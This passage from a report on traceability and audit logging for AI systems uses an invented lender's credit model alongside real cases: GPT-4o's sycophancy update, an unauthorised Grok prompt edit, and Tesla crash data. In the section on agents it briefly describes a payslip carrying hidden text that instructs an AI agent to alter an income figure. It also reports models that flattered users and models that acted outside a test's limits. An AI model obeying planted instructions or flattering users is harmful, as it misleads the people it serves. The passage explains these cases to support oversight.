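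Even a perfect method can recover only what the surviving documents contain. It might correctly match a test report to R2b from the wording, but if nobody recorded which of two similar datasets went into training run 112, or why a manager accepted a cut-off of 25%, the software can only produce a guess. A plausible guess entered in the table unmarked is worse than an empty cell, so the lender should label every reconstructed link with the date and method of its recovery.

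### When something changes

A change to the system can make old evidence irrelevant without making it false. The lender can find out which evidence to renew by following the links from whatever changed to every test that depended on it.

| Invented change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that stands |
|---|---|---|
| New model, trained on newer loans | R1, R2b | R2a, if the surrounding software is the same |
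| New prompt for a language model that drafts refusal letters | R1, because a letter could misstate the amount | R2a, R2b |
| The credit bureau sends card debt in a new format | R1, R2a, R2b | None |
| The lender also uses the scores to set credit-card limits | New requirements and tests for cards | R1, R2a, R2b, for loans only |

Retraining counts as a change even if the data and code stay the same, because a new random seed can alter the model's behaviour.

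Coarse links create unnecessary work. If the lender links every test to "the credit system", correcting a spelling mistake in a letter will mark all the evidence for renewal, and staff will soon learn to ignore the marks. Precise links avoid this, but there are more of them to maintain. A sensible compromise is to use precise links for tests that take days to repeat and coarse links for tests that a computer can rerun overnight.

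#### OpenAI's sycophancy update

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models at the time, shows what can happen when a stated aim has no test. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

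OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The company's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests required for release measured it, so in a table like the lender's, the row for this aim would have had no test result.

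An empty cell might not have stopped the release, because OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and still chose the favourable user data over the testers' doubts. But if the company had required someone to fill in the cell or sign a waiver, it would at least have had to decide openly to release the update without a test. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when it can't measure them perfectly.

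The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Evidence about each change was therefore not enough, and requirements also had to be linked to tests of the combined model.

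#### The unauthorised prompt at Grok

The instructions for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, were changed without approval. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social media platform X, including some about baseball and video games. Nearly two days later, xAI said that an employee had changed the instructions so that Grok would give a specific response on a political topic (Newsday, 2025). In the statement, which VentureBeat quoted, xAI said the change was made at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and acknowledged that someone had circumvented its review process for prompts.

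The company could date the change to the minute, so it evidently had some record of it. The published explanation did not name the employee or give a reason for the change. This was the second such case in a few months. In February, after Grok received an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, an xAI co-founder said that an employee had changed the chatbot's instructions without asking anyone for confirmation.

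A prompt is easy to overlook in change control because anyone with access can edit it in seconds, without a training run. Such an edit can still have as large an effect as a new model. xAI promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and began publishing its prompts on GitHub. Outsiders can comment on the published changes, but they can't tell whether the running system uses the published file. To show this, each version in use needs a link to the exact prompt and to the person who approved it. The software should also refuse to load a prompt that has no such link, because a rule that relied on employees' cooperation had already failed.

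#### Deciding on changes in advance

Makers of medical devices can agree on some changes with the FDA before making them. Otherwise, a significant change to an approved device may require a new application, which is awkward for a model that its maker wants to retrain regularly. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) therefore describes a plan that a company can submit with the original application. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA issued the current version in August 2025.

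The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind and accepting images from another make of scanner. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA expects that most changes to a device's indications for use (roughly, the conditions and patients it is meant for) will be too hard to assess beforehand.

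The company sets the tests and pass marks for each change in advance, which removes the temptation to choose a lenient test after seeing how the new model performs. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr, the 2025 guidance includes a traceability table that matches each change to its methods. If a change fails its tests and the company can't fix the problem, it records the result and doesn't make the change.

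The lender could write a similar plan for its quarterly retraining. It would allow retraining on newer loans with the same inputs. Each new version would have to answer correctly for 200 past refusals under R1 and keep estimated defaults below 4% under R2b. The plan would not cover adding a new input or using the scores for credit cards, which would need a separate decision.

The 2024 guidance also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Otherwise, small losses can accumulate unnoticed. If the lender compared each version only with the previous one and accepted increases of up to 0.1 percentage points in the estimated default rate, the rate could rise from 3.2% to the limit of 4% in eight quarters without any version failing the comparison.

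Under one provision, a company may repeat a failed test if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. Presumably, a broken test computer would qualify. Repeating tests makes it more likely that an inadequate model will pass by luck. If the model had a 5% chance of passing each time, and the attempts were independent, it would have a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. A lender that borrowed this rule should therefore keep every failed result and the reason for each repeat.

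## What to record while the system is in use

The lender's table of links describes each model version up to its release. To trace the refused applicant's decision to the row for version 4.2, an investigator needs a log entry from March 2024 that names the version. When deciding what to log, it is safer for a team to start from the requirements and record, for each one, what would show that the system had broken it. A team that starts with whatever is easiest to record may end up with a log full of response times and error messages.

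### Working back from a breach

The hypothetical lender breaks R1 if it cannot say what change would have led to approval, or if its answer is wrong by more than €50. To find a wrong answer by rerunning an application, a checker needs the original inputs, the model version, and everything outside the model that affected the decision, such as the cut-off and the rule for missing data.

The lender should keep the inputs as it received them, along with the values the model used. Suppose the software sorts card debt into bands before the model runs. If the entry held only the band "€5,000 to €10,000", nobody could work out from it how much less debt the applicant needed to qualify, or check whether the software had chosen the right band.

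Each entry should include the model's output so that an auditor who reruns the model can check the new result against the original. If the entry shows a 31% risk of default and the rerun gives 27%, the decision may be the same, but either the entry is missing something or the stored model is not the one that ran.

R1 covers only automatic refusals, so the entry also has to show whether an employee overrode the system. Without that field, nobody could list the cases R1 applies to.

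The system breaks R2a if it automatically refuses an application while the credit-bureau feed is down. The log entry should include facts that would let someone else detect a fault in the feed, such as the age of the bureau's data and the number of blank or zero fields. Recording the feed's status isn't enough, because the lender's own software sets that status and doesn't treat zeros as a fault. If the bureau sent zeros one day, the log would show a working feed and perhaps hundreds of refusals.

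For an application that arrives during a detected outage, the lender also records that the fallback started, when the application went to a person, and when that person decided. ISO/IEC's logging draft distinguishes a handover from its acceptance, since a person who takes control may also confirm the transfer. The distinction was meant for control of machines, but it is useful here too, because an application can sit in a reviewer's queue for a week after the software has recorded it as handed over.

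This invented entry covers the refusal of March 2024:

| Field | Entry | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Application and time | No. 118204; 14 March 2024, 09:30:12 UTC | R1, R2a |
| Inputs as received | Card debt €6,000; monthly income €2,900; amount requested €12,000; other inputs | R1 |
| Inputs as the model used them | The same values after conversion | R1 |
| Model and configuration | Version 4.2; cut-off 25%; missing-data rule 3 | R1 |
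| Output | Estimated risk of default: 31% | R1 |
| Decision | Automatic refusal | R1, R2a |
| Human override | None | R1 |
| Feed | Status "working"; data three hours old; no blanks or zeros | R2a |
| Fallback | Not triggered | R2a |
| Handover, acceptance and human decision | Not applicable | R2a |

For R2b, the lender needs only two more items for each approved loan: the employment type and a loan number that connects the approval to later repayments.

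Some events don't belong to any application. If the feed fails at night and nobody applies, the lender has no decision to attach the failure to. A gap in the log between two and five in the morning might mean that nothing happened or that logging had stopped. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft European standard EN 18229-1, counts an expected change that does not occur as an event. The lender could have the feed monitor write a short entry every minute, so that a missing entry is a sign of trouble. Over five years this would produce about 2.6 million entries, more than the number of applications, but at 100 bytes each they would need only about 260 megabytes.

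An investigator comparing two logs can mistake the order of events if the logs use different time zones. Suppose the feed log, kept in UTC, shows an outage from 13:10 to 13:50, and the decision log, kept in local time, shows an automatic refusal at 14:30. The refusal appears to have come 40 minutes after the feed recovered. If local time is an hour ahead of UTC, the refusal happened at 13:30 UTC, during the outage, and broke R2a. ISO/IEC's draft calls for timestamps accurate enough for the type of event and recommends a standard format.

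Before release, the lender can give ten entries to someone who did not build the log and ask them to check R1 and R2a. If the checker has to ask a colleague what "rule 3" was, the entry or the documents it points to are incomplete.

### What developers usually log

Developers of machine-learning software rarely seem to choose log contents this way. In *Studying Logging Practice in Machine Learning-based Applications* (2023), Foalem, Khomh and Li examined 110 open-source projects. They found fewer logging statements than earlier studies had found in conventional Java, C, C++ and Android software. Developers put most of the statements in model-training code and in code unrelated to machine learning. They logged mainly to manage data and models.

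Such logs help a developer see whether training is going well, but they contain little about individual decisions. The study counted statements in source code, so it can't show what companies record in private production systems. A bank under supervision probably logs more than a volunteer project.

In a later study, Foalem and colleagues looked at 85 projects that already used software libraries for privacy, fairness, explainability or security. Although these developers had made some effort to use AI responsibly, they generally did not log the measurements an auditor would want, such as differences in error rates between groups. A team can evidently compute a fairness measurement without recording it.

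### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German technology association VDE, the logs must help to detect emerging risks and substantial modifications, allow the provider to monitor the system after its release, and allow the deployer to monitor its operation.

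For most systems, the article doesn't specify any fields. A lender would not learn from it whether to record card debt as an exact amount or a band. The exception is remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. The log of such a system must contain at least:

- the date and time at which each use started and ended;
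- the reference database against which the system checked the input;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

Suppose a camera system wrongly matches a passer-by with a wanted man. An investigator could use these records to find the image, the watchlist and the officers who confirmed the match. But the minimum list does not include the similarity score, the threshold, the software version or what the officers concluded, so the investigator might not be able to tell whether the system performed as specified and the officers missed an obvious difference.

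The list also leaves out images that produced no match. This protects the thousands of other people who walked past the camera, but nobody can then use the log to count the wanted people the system missed. If the police had promised to miss no more than 5%, they would have to test that another way, for example by adding volunteers to a watchlist and having them walk past the camera.

According to CEN, traceability under Article 12 means that an authority or the provider must be able to use the automatic logs to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is narrower than Kroll's traceability, which also covers why people built the system as they did. The refused applicant isn't asking about the system's version or intended purpose, so the lender needs R1 as well as Article 12.

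The article did not apply to her refusal in 2024. The rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The rules for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, apply from 2 August 2028. Legislators postponed both dates partly because the technical standards were late.

### The two draft standards

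ISO/IEC's draft standard 24970 gives more detail than Article 12. It groups the triggers for logging, meaning the circumstances that should produce an entry, by where they come from:

| Origin | Examples in the draft | At the invented lender |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, outlier inputs, potential attacks, users' requests and their outcomes | An application, its result, or a feed failure |
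| Automated monitoring | Adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, out-of-domain inputs, model drift | The self-employed share of approvals passes 30% |
| Human oversight | Manual interventions and audits | An employee overrides a refusal |

A log entry can contain a timestamp, an identifier for the source, a code for the type of event, the data and the severity. The source may be a component, a user or an outside observer. People can also write entries by hand, which matters when an employee overrides the system, because only that employee knows the reason.

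Much of the information the draft requires concerns failures. In VDE's summary, it includes error codes, the operation that failed, retries, fallback, escalation and recovery. This suits R2a very well but R1 less well, because an ordinary refusal is not an error. A lender that recorded full details only when something broke would have almost nothing to show a refused applicant.

ISO/IEC makes risk the main basis for deciding which events a system should detect, which are relevant, and which to log. That keeps logs manageable, but it can conflict with a promise made to individuals. A risk manager might reasonably rate one refused loan as a minor event and log only a sample of refusals. R1 covers every automatic refusal of the past five years, so with a 10% sample the lender would break its promise to nine out of ten refused applicants. The lender can avoid this by treating the breach of a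 written requirement as a risk itself.

The draft requires the technical documentation to explain and justify the criteria for deciding which events are relevant and which to log, as well as any limits the organisation sets because of storage, processing power or privacy. An investigator who finds no record of an event can then check whether an entry is missing or the organisation chose not to log the event, and in the second case can challenge the reason.

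The documentation also has to specify what happens when logging fails, for instance because the memory is full. A lender can hold an application for a day, so its software can block any decision that it cannot record. An emergency braking system has to keep working without its log, so its developers need to add spare storage or decide which entries to discard first.

The European draft, EN 18229-1, cites the international one, 24970, as a normative reference, so its requirements include some or all of the content of 24970. Smith describes this as a deliberate division of labour under a 1991 agreement between ISO and CEN. The international standard supplies the technical specification, and the European one connects it to the AI Act. Once the EU cites a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a system that conforms to it meets the corresponding requirements of the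 Act.

In June 2026 the international standard was still a final draft, and the European one had gone out for comment on 28 May. In October, European Parliament Research reported that only one harmonised standard for the AI Act, on quality management, had appeared and that the rest were still in development. Catalogue entries list publication dates of 30 May 2027 for EN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European edition of 24970. The committees have missed earlier deadlines, so a lender preparing for December 2027 would be unwise to wait for the standards. It can use its own requirements to decide what to log now, then check the drafts for anything it missed.

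### An audit trail for language models

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, a proposal that Victor Ojewale, Harini Suresh and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University published in January 2026, extends the log beyond individual outputs. The three researchers start from the complaint that organisations scatter their records among experiment trackers, configuration files and emails. They want a single chronological record that covers the whole life of a model:

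| Stage | What the trail records |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Sources and licences of the data, filtering, training configuration, evaluation before release |
| Choice of a base model | Exact version, how the organisation obtained it, restrictions, intended and excluded uses, owner |
| Adaptation | Datasets, human feedback, prompts, safety rules, test results and their scope |
| Deployment | Version in use, settings, who can change or withdraw it, which users have access |
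| Operation | Extent of use, periodic checks, drift, incidents and what people did about them |

The trail also includes approvals and waivers as events, next to the technical changes they permitted.

The architecture has three layers. In the capture layer, software components called emitters send a structured event when, for example, a training run ends or a prompt changes. The store layer adds these events to a record in which later changes can be detected. In the use layer, auditors can select all the events for one model or deployment and put them in order. Events share a few core fields, including a time, an actor, an event type and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. An industry can add its own rules, such as requiring an approval before any event that marks a completed deployment.

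One of the proposal's scenarios is a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank could use the trail to establish which version answered the customer, which prompt and settings were active, and who had approved them. It would still have to examine the conversation and interview staff to learn why the advice was bad. According to the proposal, a trail shows the order of events but not their causes. If a customer complains two days after a prompt change, the new prompt may be the cause, but the bank would have to test the old and new prompts to find out more.

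Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian also wrote an open-source Python library to show that such a trail is feasible. A developer can attach it to a common training program with a few lines of code, and managers can enter approvals through a separate command-line tool. For a model in use, the library records the time and type of each request, how long the response took, and hashes of the request and the response. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if the text changes. The library can also store a short preview of the content.

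Hashes alone would not be enough for R1. With a hash, the lender could confirm that a copy of the application matched the original, but it could not recover the card debt figure if it had lost every copy. The proposal therefore allows an entry to point to a fuller log with stricter access controls. R1 depends on that log, so the lender has to keep it for as long as the pointer exists.

The researchers describe the library's overhead as modest but report no measurements of delay, storage or staff time. They did not test whether the trail helps auditors answer questions faster or more accurately, or whether developers behave differently when they know it exists, and they list both among the questions for future research. The library shows that a team can collect these events with little new code, and the trail could plausibly help an investigation, though this remains untested.

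### Agents

An agent is an AI system that acts by calling tools, which are programs that search files, send messages or change records. An ordinary log entry records an input and an output, but an agent may take 50 steps between the two, and any of them can have lasting effects.

Suppose the lender uses an agent to collect missing documents from applicants. A woman's recorded income changes from €2,900 to €2,090, and the lender refuses her loan. A database log correctly shows that the agent's account made the change, but not why. An employee may have given the wrong instruction, the agent may have misread a payslip, or the payslip may have contained hidden text telling the agent to alter the figure. The database might also have stored a different number from the one the agent sent.

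To distinguish these cases, the lender needs four more items for each action:

- **The instruction:** who asked for what, in the exact words, and any other text the agent had read by then, such as the payslip.
- **The tool call:** the name and version of the tool and the values the agent sent.
- **The result:** what the tool returned, including any error message.
- **The authority:** whose permissions the agent used, and what those permissions allowed.

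Teams may easily forget the last item. If the agent acts under an employee's own login, the log will show the employee changing the income. If it uses a shared account with access to every record, the log may not show whose request led to the change. The lender should record both the agent and the person for whom it acted. It should also keep a record of the permissions in force that day, since someone may tighten them after the incident.

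ISO/IEC's draft covers some of this by listing communication between a system and its components, and the use of external data, as possible sources of log entries. It also mentions handovers of decisions between AI systems, which matter when one agent delegates a task to another several steps after the original instruction.

The connection between agents and tools is less well covered. Many developers use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, to connect models to other organisations' tools. The June 2025 version of its specification recommends that the software on the model's side log tool use for auditing, but does not define what an entry should contain. Authorisation is optional. Each request has an identifier, but it only has to be unique within one session, so it can't reliably be used to match the agent operator's records with the tool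 maker's. In their roadmap for 2026, the protocol's maintainers listed audit trails among the problems companies encounter when adopting it. Until there is a common format, the lender can generate its own identifier for each task, send it with every call, and require its suppliers to store it.

Full transcripts record what an agent read and wrote as well as what it did, so they can help answer questions about its conduct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reviewed four cases in which its models had acted outside the intended limits of a test. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it found no attempt at concealment. A list of tool calls would have shown what the models did but would have given little support for either conclusion. The finding about concealment is the weaker of the two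 because a model's written reasoning has limits as evidence.

### Cost and personal data

Storage is cheap for a lender of this size. If each entry takes 20 kilobytes, five years of decisions take 2.4 million × 20 kB = 48 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. Records of agents take more space. If an agent made 50 tool calls per application and each call took 100 kilobytes, the total would be 12 terabytes, which still fits on a few hard disks.

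Logging has other drawbacks that are harder to estimate. ISO/IEC notes that it adds complexity and can slow a system down. Somebody also has to keep old formats readable and search the entries when a complaint arrives. People can't read the full log of a service that answers a million requests a day, so software has to pick out the unusual entries, and it can miss some.

For the lender, personal data is the tighter constraint. Its 48-gigabyte file would include the incomes and debts of everyone who had applied in five years, including refused applicants who never became customers. A thief could learn more from that file than from most of the lender's other records. EU data protection law requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for their purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary.

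Working back from requirements also helps here, because it gives the lender a reason for each field it records and a reason to leave out the rest. Checking R1 requires the exact card debt but not the applicant's name, so the lender can keep names in a separate file, under the application number, and give auditors access to it only when they have to contact someone. Scanned payslips can stay in the loan file, with a reference in the log.

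Removing names doesn't make the entries anonymous, because a combination of income, postcode and date of birth often identifies one person. Hashing a value may not hide it either. If an entry contains a plain hash of someone's monthly income, a thief can compute the hash of every whole number up to a million in about a second and look for the match. Mixing a key into the hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

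Logs also contain data about employees. To check R2a, the lender records how long each reviewer takes to decide. A manager could use the same figures to rank reviewers by speed, which would encourage reviewers to approve or refuse without reading. The Brown researchers warn that audit logs should not become an excuse for monitoring workers, and suggest also logging who opens the records. The lender could let managers see only the team's average time and reserve the individual figures for investigations.

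### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A lawsuit against OpenAI shows how the need to keep evidence can conflict with a promise to delete data. The New York Times sued the company in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had used its articles without permission and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. Users' conversations were potential evidence of this, but OpenAI let users delete their conversations and normally erased the deleted ones within 30 days.

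On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The news organisations had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete the evidence. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments to people uninvolved in the case. The order covered most consumer accounts, but not ChatGPT Enterprise customers or businesses with zero-retention contracts. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

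The parties later agreed to end the general duty, and OpenAI could resume normal deletion from 26 September 2025, though it had to keep what it had already preserved. The parties then disputed how many conversations the news organisations could examine. The news organisations had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. When OpenAI then tried to hand over only the conversations that a search had identified as relevant, Wang ordered it in November 2025 to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

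A random sample works well for measuring how often something happens. If one conversation in 100,000 reproduced an article, a sample of 20 million would contain about 200 examples, enough for a reasonable estimate. But the sample can't include conversations that OpenAI had erased before the order, so if users were more likely to delete conversations that reproduced articles, the estimate will be too low.

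The lender could likewise use a sample to check R2b, because a default rate describes a group. A sample would not work for R1, under which any refused applicant may ask about her own case. The lender therefore has a stronger reason to keep every refusal than the news organisations had to keep every conversation, and it can give this reason when it tells applicants how long it will hold their data. It should also build its deletion software so that staff can suspend deletion for a defined group of records, such as refusals by version 4.2. If staff could only suspend deletion for all records at once, a dispute over one model version would force the lender to keep every applicant's data.

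## Protecting the record from alteration, loss and withholding

The ombudsman's investigator has to get the refused applicant's log entry from the lender, which has an interest in what it contains. An employee might have increased the recorded card debt to make the refusal look justified, or deleted the entry. The system might never have recorded the event. Or the lender might fail to hand over an accurate entry.

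Cryptography can reveal changes and deletions to records with little computation. It helps much less with events that nobody recorded, and hardly at all when an organisation withholds an accurate record.

### Hash chains

SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns a file of any size into a 32-byte hash. Changing the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. If an outsider had recorded the hash of the applicant's entry in March 2024, the investigator could hash the lender's copy in 2026 and compare the two hashes.

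A hash chain connects the entries. For each one, the software computes

new hash = H(new entry + previous hash)

Each entry's hash depends on the previous entry's hash, so changing entry 1,000 changes its hash and all later ones. The Python library described in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* uses this method, and its verifier recomputes the chain and reports the first mismatch.

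If the chain is the only protection, an auditor who does this cannot confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, although the paper claims otherwise. An administrator who can edit the file can change an entry and recompute every later hash, which takes minutes at most for a year of the invented lender's entries. Cutting off the last 500 entries is even easier, because the remaining chain is still valid. The paper lists signatures and outside timestamps as ways to strengthen the trail, but only the outside timestamps help against an insider who also controls the signing key.

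### Merkle trees

A chain is also awkward for checking a single entry. To connect the refused applicant's entry to the latest hash in a chain like this one, the investigator would need every later entry, including other people's incomes and debts. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With eight entries, the software:

1. hashes each entry, giving h1 to h8;
2. hashes neighbouring pairs, giving h12 = H(h1 + h2), and likewise h34, h56 and h78;
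3. hashes those in pairs, giving h1234 and h5678;
4. hashes those two together, giving the top hash.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the lender supplies the entry, h4, h12 and h5678. The investigator hashes entry 3, combines the result with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678. If the result equals the top hash on file, the log contains entry 3 exactly as shown, and the investigator has confirmed this without seeing the other seven entries.

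Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. The lender makes 480,000 entries a year, which is less than 2¹⁹ (524,288), so a proof needs 19 hashes of 32 bytes, or 608 bytes. After five years the log holds 2.4 million entries, and a proof needs 22 hashes, or 704 bytes.

The top hash changes whenever the log grows, so an outsider with top hashes from two different dates also needs to know whether the later log still contains everything in the earlier one. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), solved this with a tree that can also reproduce its earlier versions. In the small example, suppose the outsider received h1234 when the log had four entries. The lender now supplies h5678, and the outsider combines it with h1234. If the result matches the new top hash, the first four entries have not changed.

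In a log of 80 million events, their prototype could prove that an event was present with about 3 kilobytes of data, where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. It handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, so it could process a year of the lender's events in under five minutes.

Their design also allows agreed deletions, with proof that nothing else has been deleted. The lender needs this because it cannot keep personal data indefinitely. It can erase an old entry but keep its hash, so that proofs for the remaining entries still work. It should add a random value to each entry before hashing, and erase that value along with the entry, so that nobody can recover the entry by testing guesses against the hash.

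### Lodging the top hash with an outsider

All these proofs end in a comparison with the top hash. If the lender holds the only copy of that hash, it can rewrite the log, compute a new top hash and pass every check. The lender therefore has to give a copy to someone else, perhaps every night. A year of nightly hashes takes up less than 12 kilobytes and contains no readable personal data.

| What the lender does | Can the outsider detect it? |
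|---|---|
| Changes or deletes an entry after lodging the hash | Yes, once someone asks for a proof |
| Changes an entry before lodging the hash | No |
| Gives two outsiders different top hashes | Only if they compare them |
| Loses the whole log | Yes, but the outsider can't restore it |
| Records something false, or nothing | No |

With nightly lodging, about 1,300 entries are open to undetected changes by the end of each day. Hourly lodging would reduce that to about 55.

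Crosby and Wallach stress that tampering goes unnoticed if nobody examines the log, and they assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible. They also want whoever submits an event to send the new top hash to auditors immediately, before anyone can persuade the submitter to help rewrite the log. The lender could do something similar by printing the entry's number and hash on each refusal letter, which would give the applicant evidence that the lender could not withdraw.

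### Web certificates and signed models

Public logs of web certificates already work like this. A certificate is an issuer's statement that an encryption key belongs to a particular website, and an attacker with a wrongly issued one can impersonate the site. Nordberg (2014), in *Auditable logs?*, noted that Certificate Transparency, the system for logging certificates, uses Merkle trees of the kind Crosby and Wallach described. Since 2018, Google's Chrome browser has rejected new certificates from public issuers unless they come with signed promises from log operators to include them. An issuer therefore gains little by keeping a certificate out of the logs.

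In September 2015, Google found in the logs that Symantec, a major issuer, had created a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec's first review found 23 unauthorised test certificates. Google found more in the logs within minutes, and Symantec then reported another 164, covering 76 domains. The Merkle tree made the logs hard to falsify, but it could not show that a certificate was improper, and Google recognised the google.com certificate as unauthorised only because it knew which certificates it had requested.

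Developers have begun to protect models in a similar way. A developer uses a secret key to create a digital signature for a hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released the first stable version of a model-signing tool, built with Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer. The tool hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes and signs the list. The same method works for datasets, which are also collections of files.

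An entry in the lender's log that says "version 4.2" doesn't prove much if someone can replace the stored file and keep the name, so the entry should also include the model's hash. A signature shows who vouched for the file and that it hasn't changed since, but not whether the model is any good. Showing that the model came from the dataset listed beside it would take a different kind of proof.

### False and missing entries

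Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious participant can insert garbage data into their log, which the tree then preserves unchanged. If the lender's software records "human override: none" for every application, including those that employees overrode, all the proofs will still verify.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's duties into practical checks. One check for human oversight is that tamper-evident logs record the system's actions and decisions. An auditor who checked only that a log was tamper-evident could easily pass one that omitted half the system's refusals.

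Sequence numbers make some omissions visible. If the lender's web form numbers each application on arrival, before anyone knows the outcome, a missing entry leaves a gap, such as the one between 118203 and 118205. If the decision software assigns the number only when it writes the entry, an application that was never logged leaves no gap. An employee could also fill a gap with an invented entry marked "withdrawn by applicant", so an auditor should contact a few of the applicants who supposedly withdrew.

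Other organisations' records provide a stronger check. Suppose the credit bureau bills the lender for 40,000 searches in March, but the lender's log contains only 39,940 applications. The difference might be repeated searches, but the lender has to account for all 60. The bureau can also confirm what card debt it reported for a given applicant. These checks work only if the two organisations' records are independent. A bureau invoice based on the lender's count would match the log however many applications were missing.

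The lender can also make the action depend on the record, as certificate logs do. If an outside printing firm sends refusal letters only when it has a receipt from the log, staff can't issue a letter without leaving an entry. This wouldn't cover refusals by telephone.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla said for more than a year that it did not have the most important data, although it did. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the undisputed facts of the crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, switched on. He had pressed the accelerator, which took the car to 62 miles an hour, and was reaching for a dropped phone. The car detected a stop sign,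 the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not warn of them or apply its emergency brakes. It hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

After a crash, a Tesla normally packages its data into a "snapshot" and sends it to the company, which can use it to make a video of what the system perceived. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui, 2025) reports that, in the crash it covers, Tesla's servers confirmed receipt within moments. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as was standard, so in effect only Tesla was meant to hold the data from then on.

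*Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) recounts the dispute that followed. The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla searched its index for the car's identifiers, found no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024, the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Their experts recovered the snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla. Tesla then admitted that it had held the data all along.

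The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding and trying to destroy evidence, and asked Judge Beth Bloom to decide the case in their favour without a trial. She refused in April 2025 because she was not persuaded that Tesla had acted wilfully, but she called its failure negligent and ordered it to pay the costs of recovering and testing the data. Some testimony is harder to explain as a failed search. Thadani and Siddiqui report testimony that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. According to Law360, a Tesla software engineer testified at the trial in July 2025 that he could not explain how the data had been deleted. The judge made her finding before that trial, and proof of deletion would not by itself establish a motive.

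Both sides used the recovered data at the trial. The video showed the car detecting a vehicle from about 170 feet away, less than two seconds before impact at that speed. Tesla's lawyer argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned him.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla must pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The company called the dispute over the data irrelevant and asked the court to throw out the verdict, but Judge Bloom upheld it in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting the company on 9 July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed another the same day and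 lists the appeal as pending.

A Merkle tree on Tesla's servers would not have helped anyone find a misplaced file. But if the car had also sent the snapshot's hash and Tesla's confirmation to an outside party, the plaintiffs could have shown in 2023 that Tesla had received the snapshot. Instead, they depended on the police having kept a box of electronics. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises Tesla owners to ask their insurer to hold a wrecked car until someone has established what happened. Keeping the car may not be enough in future. The hacker who recovered the snapshot told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had tightened access and that he could not extract such data from a new crash.

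The finding of negligence applies only to this case. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that a judge in a separate Florida lawsuit found in October 2025 that Tesla had acted wilfully or with deliberate disregard of two orders to produce documents.

### The Cruise collision

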